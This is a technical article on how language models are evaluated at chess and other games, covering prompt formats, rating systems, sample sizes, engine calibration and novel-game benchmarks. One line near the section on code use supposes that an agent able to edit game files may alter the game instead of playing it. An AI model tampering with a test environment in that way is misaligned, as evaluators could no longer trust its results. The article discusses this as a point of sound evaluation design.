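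In FEN, the position after White opens with a knight to f3 is `rnbqkbnr/pppppppp/8/8/8/5N2/PPPPPPPP/RNBQKB1R b KQkq - 1 1`. The first part describes the rows of the board from top to bottom, with capitals for White's pieces and digits for runs of empty squares. The "b" after it means Black moves next, and "KQkq" means both players may still castle on either side. The standard *LLM CHESS* grid leaves out castling rights, so a model can't always work out the legal moves from it.

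Moves can also be written in more than one notation. The usual way to write the knight's move is Nf3, but players add a letter or digit if another knight could reach the same square, and a plus sign if the move gives check. A model can therefore choose a good move and write it incorrectly. Wen and colleagues avoided this in their benchmark, ChessQA, by naming the starting and finishing squares, as in g1f3, which gives each move only one spelling.

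A format familiar from training may help a model more than a tidy one. In 2023, Carlini found that GPT-4 couldn't finish a chess game without making a few illegal moves, while OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, which continues text instead of holding a conversation, could beat him. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* explains that GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct predicts the next move without written reasoning. In chessbenchllm's November table, it was rated 1643, just above Maia-1100, while the conversational GPT-3.5-turbo was rated −500. The two models also differ in training, so the gap can't be attributed to format alone.

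### Move history and memory

A FEN position doesn't include earlier positions, so a model that sees only the current one may repeat moves without noticing. Liu and colleagues gave models the last ten moves because without them games had often ended in draws by repetition. In *LLM CHESS*, adding all previous moves raised o4-mini's score by only three points but cut its blunder rate by nearly ten points. A random opponent seldom punishes a blunder, so the score hardly reflected the improvement.

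*LLM CHESS* also starts a new conversation for every move, so a model can't return to a plan it made earlier. The paper argues that the best move depends only on the position, as it does for an engine. That is nearly true for a perfect player, but a weaker one may benefit from its earlier analysis. In early trials, though, including the move history made some models worse at following instructions. How much a model remembers between moves can matter a great deal in other games, as the two ARC-AGI-3 scores for GPT-6 Astra show.

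ChessArena's blindfold mode removes the board. The model sees the moves so far, as a conversation, and has to work out the position. GPT-4.1's rating barely changed, from 1686 with the board to 1699 without it, but DeepSeek-V3's fell from 1553 to 1437. Both models still received a list of legal moves, which shows where many of a player's own pieces are, so the ratings are weaker evidence about memory than the mode's name suggests.

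### Legal-move lists and second chances

Giving a model a list of legal moves lets the evaluator test how well it chooses moves, even if it doesn't know the rules perfectly. In Liu and colleagues' table, five models appear both with and without a list in the same mode, and all five had higher ratings with it, by 37 to 203 points. Most of these gaps are individually within the margin of error, but five gains out of five are unlikely to happen by chance.

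In *LLM CHESS*, removing the list of legal moves lowered o4-mini's score from 95.0% to 86.7% when both versions gave the board in FEN. Grok 3 Mini lost 27 points in the same comparison. The version without the list used FEN because the standard grid doesn't contain enough information to work out the legal moves. An evaluator who compared that version with the standard setup, where o4-mini scored 73.3%, could easily conclude that removing the list had helped.

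The rule on retries determines how much an illegal move affects a model's results. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 at its high reasoning setting made a legal move on the first attempt 98.2% of the time. If its errors are independent, it would attempt at least one illegal move in about 52% of games in which it makes 40 moves. A harness that ended the game at the first illegal move would make it lose about half its games for that reason alone, while one that allowed four attempts would hardly affect its results. The message after a failed attempt matters too. After an illegal move, *LLM CHESS* sends the model the position in FEN, so a model that began with the incomplete grid gets the full position only after making a mistake.

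### Reasoning budgets, time limits and prompts

In ChessArena's bullet mode, the harness rejects any reply that contains reasoning. GPT-4.1 fell from 1686 to 1583 under this rule, and DeepSeek-V3 fell from 1553 to 1382. The effect can be far larger for models that developers have trained to reason at length. chessbenchllm gives these ratings at different reasoning settings:

| Reasoning setting | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.5 |
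|---|---|---|
| None or minimal | 328 | 103 |
| Low | 649 | 523 |
| Medium | 1866 | 464 |
| High | 1755 | 378 |
| Extra high | not available | 501 |

Gemini 3 Flash gained about 1,200 points between the low and medium settings, while the cost of a game rose from about $0.13 to $1.27. GPT-5.5 gained nothing measurable above the low setting, so evaluators need to test several settings for each model instead of assuming the highest is best.

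Long reasoning can also run into time limits. *LLM CHESS* found that OpenAI's models timed out more often at higher reasoning settings. It excluded the timed-out games from the results against the random player but included them in the results against Dragon 1, so the Dragon ratings partly measure how quickly the provider's servers respond. Timeouts are less of a problem in Game Arena, which allowed 60 minutes for each move in August 2025, according to Jacobs in *Top AI models from OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic to compete*.

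Evaluators also choose the instructions. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* used software to rewrite a one-sentence instruction. The new prompts helped some models, made no difference to others and made some worse. Giving every model the same prompt is simple and easy to reproduce, but the prompt may suit some models better than others.

Together, such choices may explain a large disagreement between two recent tests. Bhaskar and colleagues estimated a rating of 2071 for GPT-5.6-Sol at high reasoning, while chessbenchllm gives 1587 for the same model and setting. The tests use different Lichess scales, one for fast games and one for slow ones, but this is unlikely to account for a gap of nearly 500 points because Gemini 3.1 Pro has almost the same rating in both, 2201 and 2178. The tests also used different opponents and few games, which may also have contributed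 to the gap.

### Illegal moves as a separate measurement

A rating doesn't show whether a model lost because it misread the position or because it chose a poor move. The share of moves that are legal at the first attempt helps separate the two. At their high settings, GPT-5.2 and GPT-6 Astra made legal moves 99.7% and 99.5% of the time, but their ratings were 1072 and 1996, so the difference in strength must come almost entirely from the quality of their legal moves. Similarly, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max never lost to the random player in *LLM CHESS* through invalid replies, but it drew 29 of its 30 games and won none.

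At the other extreme, Llama 3.3 70B made a legal move on its first attempt only 53.8% of the time and had a rating of −500 on chessbenchllm, 900 points below a player that picks legal moves at random. It is hard to see how a model could play that much worse than random unless it was losing games through illegal moves.

The meaning of an illegal move depends on the harness. If the prompt lists the legal moves, an illegal answer is a failure to follow instructions or to write the move correctly. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* reports that models given such a list still made illegal moves 0.2% to 9.0% of the time when they wrote out their answers, and it attributes some of these to bad formatting. One system that could only select a move from the list made none. To measure whether a model tracks the position, the evaluator should remove the list and compare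 the rate of illegal moves when the model receives the full position at every turn with the rate when it receives only the moves so far. Any increase in the second condition comes from having to keep track of the board.

The harness should also record what was wrong with each illegal move. A model that tries to move a piece from an empty square has probably lost track of the position. A model that moves a piece shielding its king may have tracked the position correctly but missed a consequence of the rules.

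Games are a lenient test of the rules, because a player needs only one legal move out of about 30 each turn. Liu and colleagues asked harder questions about 200 positions. The model had to name the piece on a given square and list all its legal moves. Some squares were empty or held an opponent's piece, so the right answer was that there were no legal moves. The scoring counted both the share of listed moves that were legal and the share of legal moves that were listed, so a model couldn't do well by naming just one legal move.

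ChessQA goes further, with 50 tasks in five categories:

- 11 tasks on the rules and the board, such as listing every legal move
- 6 on recognising patterns, such as a piece that attacks two others at once
- 24 on finding the first move of a short puzzle
- 5 on choosing the engine's evaluation of a position from several options
- 4 on choosing the comment that best describes a position

Three of the rules tasks measure tracking directly. The model receives a position and a list of moves, and must write the resulting position in FEN. The lists contain one to five moves in the first task, six to ten in the second and 11 to 15 in the third, so evaluators can see how quickly errors accumulate. Wen and colleagues found persistent weaknesses in all five categories in the models of 2025. The categories can help an evaluator find the cause of a bad game. If a model fails the tracking tasks, it may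 be playing poor moves because it is tracking the board incorrectly, and a test of its strategy should give it the position at every turn.

### Assigning credit by removing parts

Some systems contain a specialised chess program, so the evaluator has to work out how much of the system's strength comes from that program. QUEEN, for example, is a language model with a Leela chess network inside it. Bhaskar and colleagues tested an early version of QUEEN with parts missing.

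| System | Rating | Puzzles where the first move was not a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Finished QUEEN | 2697 | 91.6% |
| Early version | 1782 | 73.9% |
| Early version with a written list of pieces instead of the network | 514 | 9.7% |
| Early version without its initial training on chess questions | 514 | 1.3% |

Removing the network from an early version of QUEEN lowered its Elo rating from 1782 to 514. This drop of 1,268 points is a lower limit, because the version without the network lost every game. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) calculated a drop of 2,183 points, but it compared 514 with 2697, the rating of the finished system after seven more rounds of training. Nobody removed the network and then repeated those seven rounds, so its contribution to the finished system is unknown.

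The version in the last row kept the Leela network but skipped the training questions, such as which pieces can give check, that taught the language model to interpret the network's signals. It also lost all its games, because the language model couldn't use the network's knowledge without that training. Removing either part therefore seems to eliminate nearly all of the early version's strength, so the evaluator can't add up the parts' contributions.

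According to Novaknown, the Leela network has a rating of 2987 without the language model, although Bhaskar and colleagues don't explain how they measured it. If the figure is right, adding the language model makes the system 290 points weaker, and the model's contribution is its explanations.

Bhaskar and colleagues also checked whether QUEEN simply repeats the network's choice. In 1,000 positions with at least five moves of nearly equal quality, it chose the network's top move 46.2% of the time, and they concluded that it doesn't just copy. This is weak evidence, because an imperfect copy would also often choose a different move in such positions. Positions with only one good move would be a better test, especially ones where the network is wrong.

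### When the model can write and run code

A model with access to code can write a program that searches ahead and let the program choose its moves. The result then depends on the model's programming ability as well as its chess ability. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) compares chess engines that AI coding agents wrote in many programming languages. The strongest engine was written in Java and rated about 2096, but other Java sessions produced engines rated as low as 1509. The Ruby engines written by two agents were rated about 400 points apart. Engines in LaTeX and CSS, which are languages for formatting documents and web pages, never won a game.

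These engines all play the same game, so their ratings mostly reflect programming decisions. An engine in a slow language examines fewer positions in the same time. The study found that strength also depended on which features the agent included and how rigorously it checked its engine. The language model's judgement of a position may have no effect once the program is running.

The evaluator should therefore decide what the test is meant to measure before choosing what the model may use.

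| What the model can use | Question the result answers |
|---|---|
| The position and a list of legal moves | How well does it choose a move? |
| The position only | Can it also work out which moves are legal? |
| The moves so far, without the position | Can it also keep track of the board? |
| Code, but no chess software | Can it write a good chess program and use it? |
| Code and a ready-made engine | Can it find and operate a suitable tool? |

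Which of these conditions is right depends on the purpose of the evaluation. A company that wants an agent to solve scheduling problems may care only about the result, in which case the realistic test lets the agent write a search program. A researcher who wants to know how far a model can plan unaided has to withhold code tools, including any that the model's provider turns on by default.

The evaluator should fix and report the computing time of the model's program, as with any program that searches. Letting the program play some games by itself also helps. If the program does as well alone as when the model chooses when to follow its advice, the model contributed the program but no further judgement during play.

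An agent that can edit the game's files may alter the game instead of playing it, so the harness should keep the board and the rules where the agent can't change them.

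## Turning game results into ratings

Winning 60% of games against a random player is a much weaker result than winning 60% against a grandmaster. A rating adjusts for opponents' strength, so evaluators can compare models that played different opponents.

### The Elo formula and the Bradley-Terry model

Arpad Elo designed the rating system that most chess ratings still follow. Under his formula, a player with rating R_A has an expected score against a player with rating R_B of

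E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where a win scores 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. Equal players expect 50%. A lead of 100 points raises this to 64%, 200 points to 76% and 400 points to 91%. Only the difference matters, so adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would change none of the predictions.

The 1952 Bradley-Terry model gives each player i a positive strength γ_i and sets the chance that i beats j at γ_i / (γ_i + γ_j). A player with strength 3 beats a player with strength 1 three times in four. Setting the rating R = 400 log10 γ gives the Elo formula. Chess websites update ratings as results come in because people's skill changes. A fixed version of a language model doesn't change, so an evaluator can estimate strengths from all the results at once, and the order of the games has no effect.

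Let W_i be player i's total score and N_ij the number of games between i and j. The best-fitting strengths maximise

Σ W_i log γ_i − Σ N_ij log(γ_i + γ_j),

which measures how likely the strengths make the observed results. The first sum runs over players and the second over pairs. At the maximum, every player's expected total equals the total it actually scored.

Suppose A, B and C play ten games per pair, and A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each by 7–3. A has 14 points, B has 10 and C has 6. B lost to A by the same margin as it beat C, so its rating lies halfway between theirs. If C is rated 0, B is rated g and A is rated 2g, then g is the value that gives A an expected total of 14 points.

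| g | A's expected score against B | A's expected score against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.7 | 6.4 | 12.1 |
| 100 | 6.4 | 7.6 | 14.0 |
| 150 | 7.0 | 8.5 | 15.5 |

The ratings are therefore 200, 100 and 0. The 200-point gap between A and C is a compromise, because A's 7–3 result against C alone implies a gap of 147 points, while the two results involving B together imply a gap of 294.

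A player that wins every game has no best-fitting rating, since a higher one always makes the results more likely. Software usually solves this by adding a small penalty for extreme ratings.

### How many games a rating needs

If two equal players play n games without draws, the standard error of the score is 0.5/√n. Near equality, one rating point changes the expected score by ln(10)/1600, or about 0.00144. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a standard error of about 347/√n rating points.

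| Games | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 110 | ±215 |
| 40 | 55 | ±108 |
| 400 | 17 | ±34 |
| 4,600 | 5 | ±10 |

Halving a rating's margin of error takes four times as many games. Bhaskar and colleagues rated Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6-Sol on 32 games each, so each rating has a margin of error of at least 120 points either way unless many games were draws. The 130-point gap between the two models could easily be due to chance.

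Draws make the rating estimate less noisy. CCRL (2026), which rates chess programs by playing them against each other, listed nearly two million blitz games in May 2026, of which 45.9% were draws. At that rate, the margin of error for 40 games between equal players falls from ±108 rating points without draws to about ±79.

Lopsided pairings increase a rating's standard error. *LLM CHESS* calculates this error by summing E(1 − E)(ln 10/400)² over all games, where E is the expected score, and taking one over the square root of the sum. For n games between equal players, this gives 347/√n. Against an opponent 400 points weaker, E(1 − E) falls from 0.25 to 0.083, so each game provides a third as much information. An evaluator with a small budget should therefore choose opponents close to the model's own strength.

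### Getting more information from each game

In the CCRL games, White scored 54.6%, an advantage worth about 32 rating points. The advantage cancels out if every model plays both colours equally often. *LLM CHESS* always has the model play Black and adds a constant to the model's rating to compensate, which is accurate only if the constant is right for language models.

Engine developers also play each opening twice, with the colours swapped, for the same reason. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* explains that scoring each pair of games as one result with five possible values, from two losses to two wins, saves a substantial amount of testing. In *Fixed nodes games and the pentanomial model*, a 2019 forum discussion, Laskos reported that pairing cut the variance by 9% to 17%, depending on the openings and the amount of search, which is equivalent to playing 10% to 20% more games.

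Luck affects poker results far more. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues reduced its effect by having both models in a pair play the same cards, in sequences of 100 hands. Some luck remains because the models make different decisions with the same cards, and each sees the earlier hands and can adapt to its opponent.

The other remedy was to play more hands. Each of the 45 pairs among the ten models played 20,000 hands, for a total of 900,000, or 180,000 per model. GPT-5.2 won 46.6 big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets), with a 95% interval from 40 to 54. An earlier online contest, PokerBattle, ran about 3,800 hands per model. With that few hands, the margin of ±7 would grow to about ±48, so it would be unclear whether even the best model was winning money.

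Evaluators can also play fewer games by stopping once the answer is clear. Measuring the difference between two engines to within 5 rating points takes about 18,500 games if none are drawn. But stopping as soon as the lead looks significant is invalid. Evaluators who check after every game will eventually see a significant-looking lead even between equal engines.

The sequential probability ratio test allows for this repeated checking. *Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, a page for engine developers, gives an example that tests the hypothesis that a new version is 0 points stronger against the hypothesis that it is 5 points stronger, with a 5% error rate for each. After each game, the software updates the logarithm of how many times more likely the results are if the version is 5 points stronger. Without draws, a win adds about 0.0143 and a loss subtracts about 0.0145. The developer accepts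 the new version when the total reaches ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, and rejects it at −2.94. A much better or much worse version reaches a limit quickly, while one that is 2 or 3 points stronger takes longest.

### Game Arena's first three games

Kaggle, Google's data-science competition site, runs Game Arena with Google DeepMind. Google opened it with a knockout tournament but planned to rank models on more than a hundred games between every pair. The competition that Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues later described used 40 chess games per pair, with each model playing White in 20.

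Eleven models played chess, each playing 400 games. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model, counted draws as half a win, and set the weakest model, DeepSeek V3.2, to zero. Gemini 3 Pro was rated 1325 and Gemini 3 Flash 1297. Each rating had a margin of error of about 100 points, so the order of the top two was uncertain.

The ranking changed little in the second competition, which made the models start from popular openings because they had all favoured the Sicilian Defence. The top two swapped places, no other model changed position, and no rating moved by more than 75 points. Each forced opening lasted only one move per side, though, so the models could still follow lines they had memorised.

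In Werewolf, two of the eight players are secretly werewolves and the rest try to identify them. Rating models on this game needs a different method because a model's win rate depends on its team and role as well as its skill. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues ran about 31,500 games, compared models in the same role, and gave more weight to the roles that best separated strong models from weak ones.

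### How the scheduler stops early

By November 2026, Game Arena had ten games and 39 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Plomecka and colleagues kept chess and poker and added four board games with no hidden information: checkers, Four in a Row, Dots and Boxes, and Lines of Action. The other four games are Dark Hex, where players can't see each other's stones, a bargaining game, a word-association game for teams, and a game in which teammates collect coins without talking.

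Each pair played at most 40 episodes in most games, 80 in Four in a Row and bargaining, and 200 in poker, where an episode is a 100-hand match. Playing every pair to the maximum would have taken 384,200 episodes. The scheduler used 147,015, or 61.7% fewer, and cut the cost from about $3.8 million to $1.4 million.

About every four minutes, the scheduler goes through these steps for each game:

1. It fits a Bradley-Terry model to the finished episodes.
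2. For each pair of models, it divides the gap between their ratings by the standard error of the gap, and converts the result into a confidence q that it has the two in the right order.
3. If q is 0.95 or less, it keeps the full target T. Above 0.95, it multiplies T by 1 − x³, where x = 20(q − 0.95), and rounds down.
4. It requests more episodes for any pair that is still below its target.

In chess, the target T is 20 games with each colour. If the gap between two models is 2.33 times its standard error, q is 0.99 and x is 0.8, so the scheduler keeps 48.8% of the target. Rounded down, that is nine games with each colour, or 18 in total instead of 40. If later results reduce the confidence, the target rises again and the games resume. Two models may need few games against each other, because their results against shared opponents also reduce the uncertainty.

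Pairs within 40 points of each other used 95.6% of their maximum, and pairs at least 500 points apart used 15.5%. The savings ranged from 50.5% in bargaining to 72.7% in Four in a Row.

The headline figure has two weaknesses. In the two team games, the scheduler mistakenly counted each episode as four results, so its confidence rose too soon. The saving in the other eight games was 61.9%, so this error barely affects the overall figure. The bigger problem is that Plomecka and colleagues chose the maximum number of episodes for each game for practical reasons, rather than calculating how many a given precision requires. With lower limits, the same scheduler would have saved less.

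To check whether skipping games damages the ranking, the scheduler was rerun on the recorded results of an earlier chess tournament in which 18 models had played all 6,120 games. It needed 1,462 games on average and put 98.9% of pairs in the same order as the full tournament, compared with 97.9% when the same number of games was divided equally among the pairs. The scheduler also found the same top five as the full tournament every time, while equal division did so 54.5% of the time.

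The scheduler was no better than the equal division at estimating the ratings themselves, with a typical error of 36 points against 34. It also ranked the full tournament's second-placed model first in 77.5% of the reruns, although only 6.7 points separated the top two in that tournament. The check covers only chess, but simulations with 10 to 50 artificial models of known strength also produced accurate rankings with far fewer games.

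### What a chess rating of 1,648 means

In the November chess table, Gemini 4 Carbon is rated 1,648 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lowest-rated model, is rated zero. If Plomecka and colleagues removed Sonnet 4.5, the next-lowest model would become the zero point and Carbon's rating would drop by about 50 points without any change in its play. A rating of 1,648 on this scale is therefore not comparable to a human player's rating of 1,648.

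Carbon and Sonnet 4.5 never played each other, because the organisers had retired Sonnet 4.5 before Carbon arrived. Their 1,648-point rating gap comes from a chain of results against the models between them. Taken literally, the gap means that Carbon would lose about one game in 13,000, but 40 games per pair is too few to check this.

Smaller rating gaps are easier to interpret. In Game Arena, GPT-6 Astra is rated 1,437, which is 211 points below Carbon, so Carbon should score about 77% against it. In chessbenchllm's table, both ratings are more than 500 points higher, but the gap is similar, at 247 points.

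Published ratings for one model can therefore look contradictory. In August 2025, Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* gave o3 an "estimated human rating" of 1686. However, o3 is rated 1009 in Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues' results and 931 in the November table. The first rating is meant to match a human scale, while the other two are distances from the weakest model in two different groups.

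### Calibrating against engines

A fixed reference point makes a rating scale easier to interpret. Jones could use perfect play as the zero point on small Hex boards, but perfect play in chess is unknown. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues instead played their models against several Stockfish skill levels and used those levels' CCRL ratings to estimate the models' ratings.

Converting a model's results against an engine into a rating requires knowing how strong the engine is at each setting. The chess engine Stockfish has 21 skill levels, and at the lower ones it deliberately picks worse moves more often. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) gives the Stockfish project's official estimates of about 1,320 for level 0 and 2,204 for level 5. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* measured level 5 on a laptop by playing it against two engines with published CCRL ratings,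 and got 1,658, with a margin of 126 points. A model that scored 50% against level 5 could therefore be rated either 1,658 or 2,204, depending on which estimate is used.

Hardware and time limits probably account for part of the difference. At a fixed level, Stockfish plays better on a faster machine. In the same programming-languages study, one engine was rated about 300 points higher under one combination of time limit and Stockfish setting than under another. Stockfish can also be set to a target Elo rating, but the study found that settings of 2400 and 2600 were only about 100 points apart in real strength. Evaluators should therefore measure the strength of their reference engines on the hardware and at the time limit they will use in the test.

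Calibration also fails outside the range of the engines. A model much weaker than the weakest setting loses every game, which shows only that its rating is low. *LLM CHESS* extended its scale downwards by having a random player play 1,000 games against each of four weak settings of the engine Dragon. This gave the random player a rating of −122, and models that can't score against Dragon can play the random player instead. Each extra link in this chain of comparisons adds error and relies on the assumption that rating gaps add up.

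Even a rating that is well calibrated against engines may not hold against people. Ruoss and colleagues' ratings against people and against programs differed by 600 points, so the choice of opponents can matter more than the number of games.

### Where a single number fails

Every rating depends on the pool of players. When 16 new models joined Game Arena, GPT-5.5's common rating across all the games fell from 311 to 284, although neither the model nor its harness had changed. Plomecka and colleagues limit such shifts by fixing the average rating of 15 unchanged models at its earlier value, so that a new weakest model doesn't raise everyone else's rating. They had updated the harness for eight other models, whose ratings rose by 21 to 101 points. A reader comparing the two tables could wrongly attribute those gains to the models rather than the harness.

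Rating each player with a single number also assumes that strength is transitive, meaning that if A is stronger than B and B is stronger than C, then A is stronger than C. Suppose one player always chooses rock, another paper and a third scissors. Each beats one opponent and loses to the other, so the fit gives them equal ratings and predicts a 50% chance of winning in every game, though each result is certain. If a second player who always chooses rock joins, paper beats two opponents and is rated 183 points above scissors, even though scissors always beats it.

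*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) describes how near-copies of an agent can distort Elo ratings, which is a concern for any leaderboard that lists many related models from the same company. Cycles also occur in real games. For example, an attacker program beats the Go program KataGo, KataGo beats human amateurs, and human amateurs beat the attacker.

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues looked for cycles in their Werewolf results by drawing an arrow from each model to every model it had beaten more often than it had lost to. The eight models formed no cycle. When they randomly sampled the games, samples as large as the full set had 0.05 cycles on average, but samples of 1,000 games had about two. A cycle in a small tournament may therefore be noise.

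Ratings can also fail when strength is transitive. In the three-player example, the results put A above B and B above C, but no set of ratings reproduces three 7–3 results. Luck could explain the mismatch over ten games per pair, but the same mismatch over 1,000 would show that the gap between A and C isn't the sum of the other two gaps. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) argues that real games are largely transitive but not additive. Ratings may therefore rank players correctly but predict their scores wrongly, especially when the players are far apart in strength.

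Game Arena's common rating assumes that one underlying strength explains results in all ten games. Plomecka and colleagues reduce each episode to a win, draw or loss because the games' scores come in incompatible units, such as chips and points. They then weight the episodes so that every game counts equally. Without the weights, poker, with 29,932 episodes, would count more than three times as much as chess, with 8,838.

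They tested this choice by combining the games in six other ways. Between 20 and 31 of the 741 pairs of models changed order, and five of the six methods gave the same top four. The top four also stayed the same whichever game they left out. So the ranking doesn't depend much on the weights, but these checks can't show that a single ability exists, because every method reduces a model to one number.

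Another of their simulations counts against the assumption. They removed each model in turn and added it back, letting the scheduler choose its games. The three top-ranked models ended 61 to 71 points below their actual common ratings, and random variation in the results didn't explain the drop. Two models are 235 points apart on average within a single game but only 92 points apart on the common scale, because their relative strength varies from game to game. The common rating therefore depends on which opponents a model plays most in each game, and the scheduler favours close opponents. Plomecka and colleagues acknowledge that the common rating assumes a single transitive strength for each model, and also publish a separate table for each game.

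## Testing on games the system has not met

Developers know that evaluators use chess and poker, so they can train models on those games. Evaluators can instead test on games invented after the model's training ended. These games are harder to grade because they have no strong engine to judge the moves and no pool of rated players.

### Rules that arrive just before play

Testing on unfamiliar games is older than language models. In 2005 the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence hosted the first General Game Playing competition, which Genesereth, Love and Pell described in *AI Magazine* that year. Entrants wrote their programs without knowing which games the programs would face. Just before each match, the organisers sent the programs the rules in a logic language that a computer can run. The programs had a short time to prepare, then played without human help.

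Nobody can write an evaluation function by hand for a game they haven't seen. Some early programs tried to derive one from the rules. CadiaPlayer, from Reykjavik University, won the AAAI General Game Playing Competition in 2007 and 2008 with Monte Carlo tree search, which evaluates moves by playing random games and so needs only the rules. AlphaZero's method also needs only the rules, but it learns from millions of training games, which it can't play in a few minutes.

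A program that receives the rules as code can compute the result of any move exactly. A language model that reads them in English has to work out the result itself, so its score depends on how well it follows the rules as well as how well it plans.

### Changing the rules of a known game

An evaluator can also alter a familiar game. Chess960 shuffles the back row, identically for both sides, with the bishops on squares of opposite colours and the king between the rooks. This allows 960 starting positions, and memorised openings help little in most of them. But the pieces move as usual, so a player's knowledge of tactics and endings carries over, and a good result may still reflect heavy training on chess.

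Swapping the starting squares of the knights and bishops tests recall more directly. The common opening move from g1 to f3 becomes illegal, because the piece on g1 is now a bishop. The evaluator can ask whether a short opening is legal in ordinary chess and in the swapped version. A model that answers from memory will do well only on the ordinary one. The evaluator should also ask which piece stands on g1, to catch a model that misread the instructions.

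A model's developer can train on any game variant that becomes popular with evaluators. Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026) therefore uses 100 positions from an undisclosed variant of a well-known game. Epoch AI built them much like its chess puzzles. It has published no prompts, example positions or transcripts, so outsiders can't check the puzzles for mistakes.

### Games written by a language model

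Writing new games by hand is slow. In *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o1 write the rules of 1,000 two-player games and then the code to run them, for $1,162 in total. They kept 126 of the games for their benchmark, gg-bench. In one of these games, Prime Claim, the players take turns claiming the numbers from 1 to 25. A prime number scores its own value, and any other number also gives points to the opponent.

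Verma and colleagues made their own opponents, in four steps:

1. They discarded games that crashed, never ended or had too many possible moves.
2. They trained a program on each remaining game by self-play for a million steps and saved four versions of it along the way.
3. They played the versions against each other, six games per pair, and found the pair with the most lopsided result.
4. They made the loser of that pair the language models' opponent, and dropped the game if no version had won more than 80% of its games against another.

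The last step ensures that some player can beat the opponent, and the stronger versions won 91% of their games on average. But six games is a small sample. If two players were equally good, one of them would still win at least five of the six games about 22% of the time, so a game that depends mostly on luck could pass the check.

Each language model received the rules, the current position and a list of legal moves, and played 30 rounds of every game. The four models that answered without long reasoning, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, won between 7% and 10% of their rounds. The three reasoning models won between 31% and 36%, with o1 highest. Few of GPT-4o's losses came from invalid moves, so it lost mostly by choosing poor valid moves.

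These results are for models from 2024 and early 2025. No people played the games, so there are no human results for comparison, and a 36% win rate could be good or poor for a beginner. The opponents also vary in strength from game to game, and Verma and colleagues deliberately didn't use the strongest ones they had.

New games aren't necessarily unfamiliar. When GPT-4o, rather than o1, wrote the games, only ten of 1,000 passed the checks, and eight of those were close copies of tic-tac-toe. Games that are easy to program were also more likely to pass, so the share of games about numbers rose from 20% to 37%, while the share of combat games fell from 31% to 9%.

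Some of the games, like the stone game, have a short winning rule. In Isolation, players take turns claiming squares on a line of 13, never next to a claimed square, and a player who can't move loses. The first player can always win by claiming the middle square and then mirroring every reply on the opposite side. A model that finds this strategy, or was trained on text about similar games, needs no search.

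### Copies of popular video games

Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *AI GAMESTORE*, started from games that people already enjoy. They collected 7,500 entries from Apple's App Store charts in 15 countries and 500 independent games from Steam, and kept those with high ratings and many reviews. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to identify which could become short games with a numerical score, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write simplified versions of 100 of them. The researchers played each one and asked for corrections until it worked. Each game took about half an hour to make, and people can suggest new mechanics to create variants.

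The researchers recruited 106 people online, each of whom played ten of the games for two minutes per game. Seven models played for the same amount of game time. The software paused each game every second so the model could look at recent screenshots, update its notes and choose its next actions. The best model's overall score was 8.5% of the human median. Counting the pauses, the models took at least 12 times as long as people.

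The overall figure is a geometric mean, which very low scores pull down sharply. Ying and colleagues set the human median to 100 in each game and raised any score below 1 to 1. A model that matched the human median in two games and scored nothing in a third would get the cube root of 100 × 100 × 1, or about 22, compared with an ordinary average of 67. The models scored almost nothing on 30–40% of the games and typically 10–30% of the human median on most of the others, which is enough to produce an overall figure near 8.5.

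The models did about as badly on puzzles and turn-based games that require little timing, so slow reactions don't seem to explain the gap, even though the models could act only on what they saw once a second. They had the most trouble with games that require memory, planning or working out how the game behaves. The models date from 2025, so their scores don't show what current models can do.

Many of these games resemble well-known phone games that the models' training data probably describes, so in that respect they are less novel than the ones in gg-bench. To limit direct contamination, Ying and colleagues published only a tenth of the games.

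### ARC-AGI-3 and its missing instructions

ARC-AGI-3 goes further than either benchmark by not telling the player the rules or the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize foundation's technical paper, describes 135 environments, each a small game with several levels. The player sees a 64×64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts. The first level is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels require the player to combine what they have learned.

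The foundation set up a small studio to design the games. Its designers avoided letters, numbers and cultural symbols, such as green for "go", so that players couldn't rely on already knowing them. To check that two games were different, they looked for a single program that solved both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions. They also tested the games with random play and aimed to reject levels that it solved more than once in 10,000 attempts, although they tolerated lucky wins on tutorial levels.

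Of the 135 environments, 25 are public and serve only as a demonstration, 55 are semi-private and used to test commercial models through their developers' servers, and 55 are fully private and used for a competition. The public set is easier and leaves out many of the ideas in the private sets. The foundation never counts public scores as official results. To show why, it released software that scores 100% on every public game by replaying recorded human solutions.

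About ten members of the public tried each game without instructions, and the ARC Prize Foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. Its statement that people can solve 100% of the environments means that every game met this standard, but it is easy to misread as an average score. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games, of which 145 (42%) succeeded. All ten players finished one game, while only two of 14 finished another.

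### How the score works

The score counts actions, so it rewards a player for learning a game from little experience. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the AI uses a, its score for the level is

(h / a)².

An AI that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. The formula does not include the time or computation the AI uses to think. The software stops the AI after it has used five times the baseline number of actions. This lowers its score very little, because finishing a level at that limit would earn only 4%.

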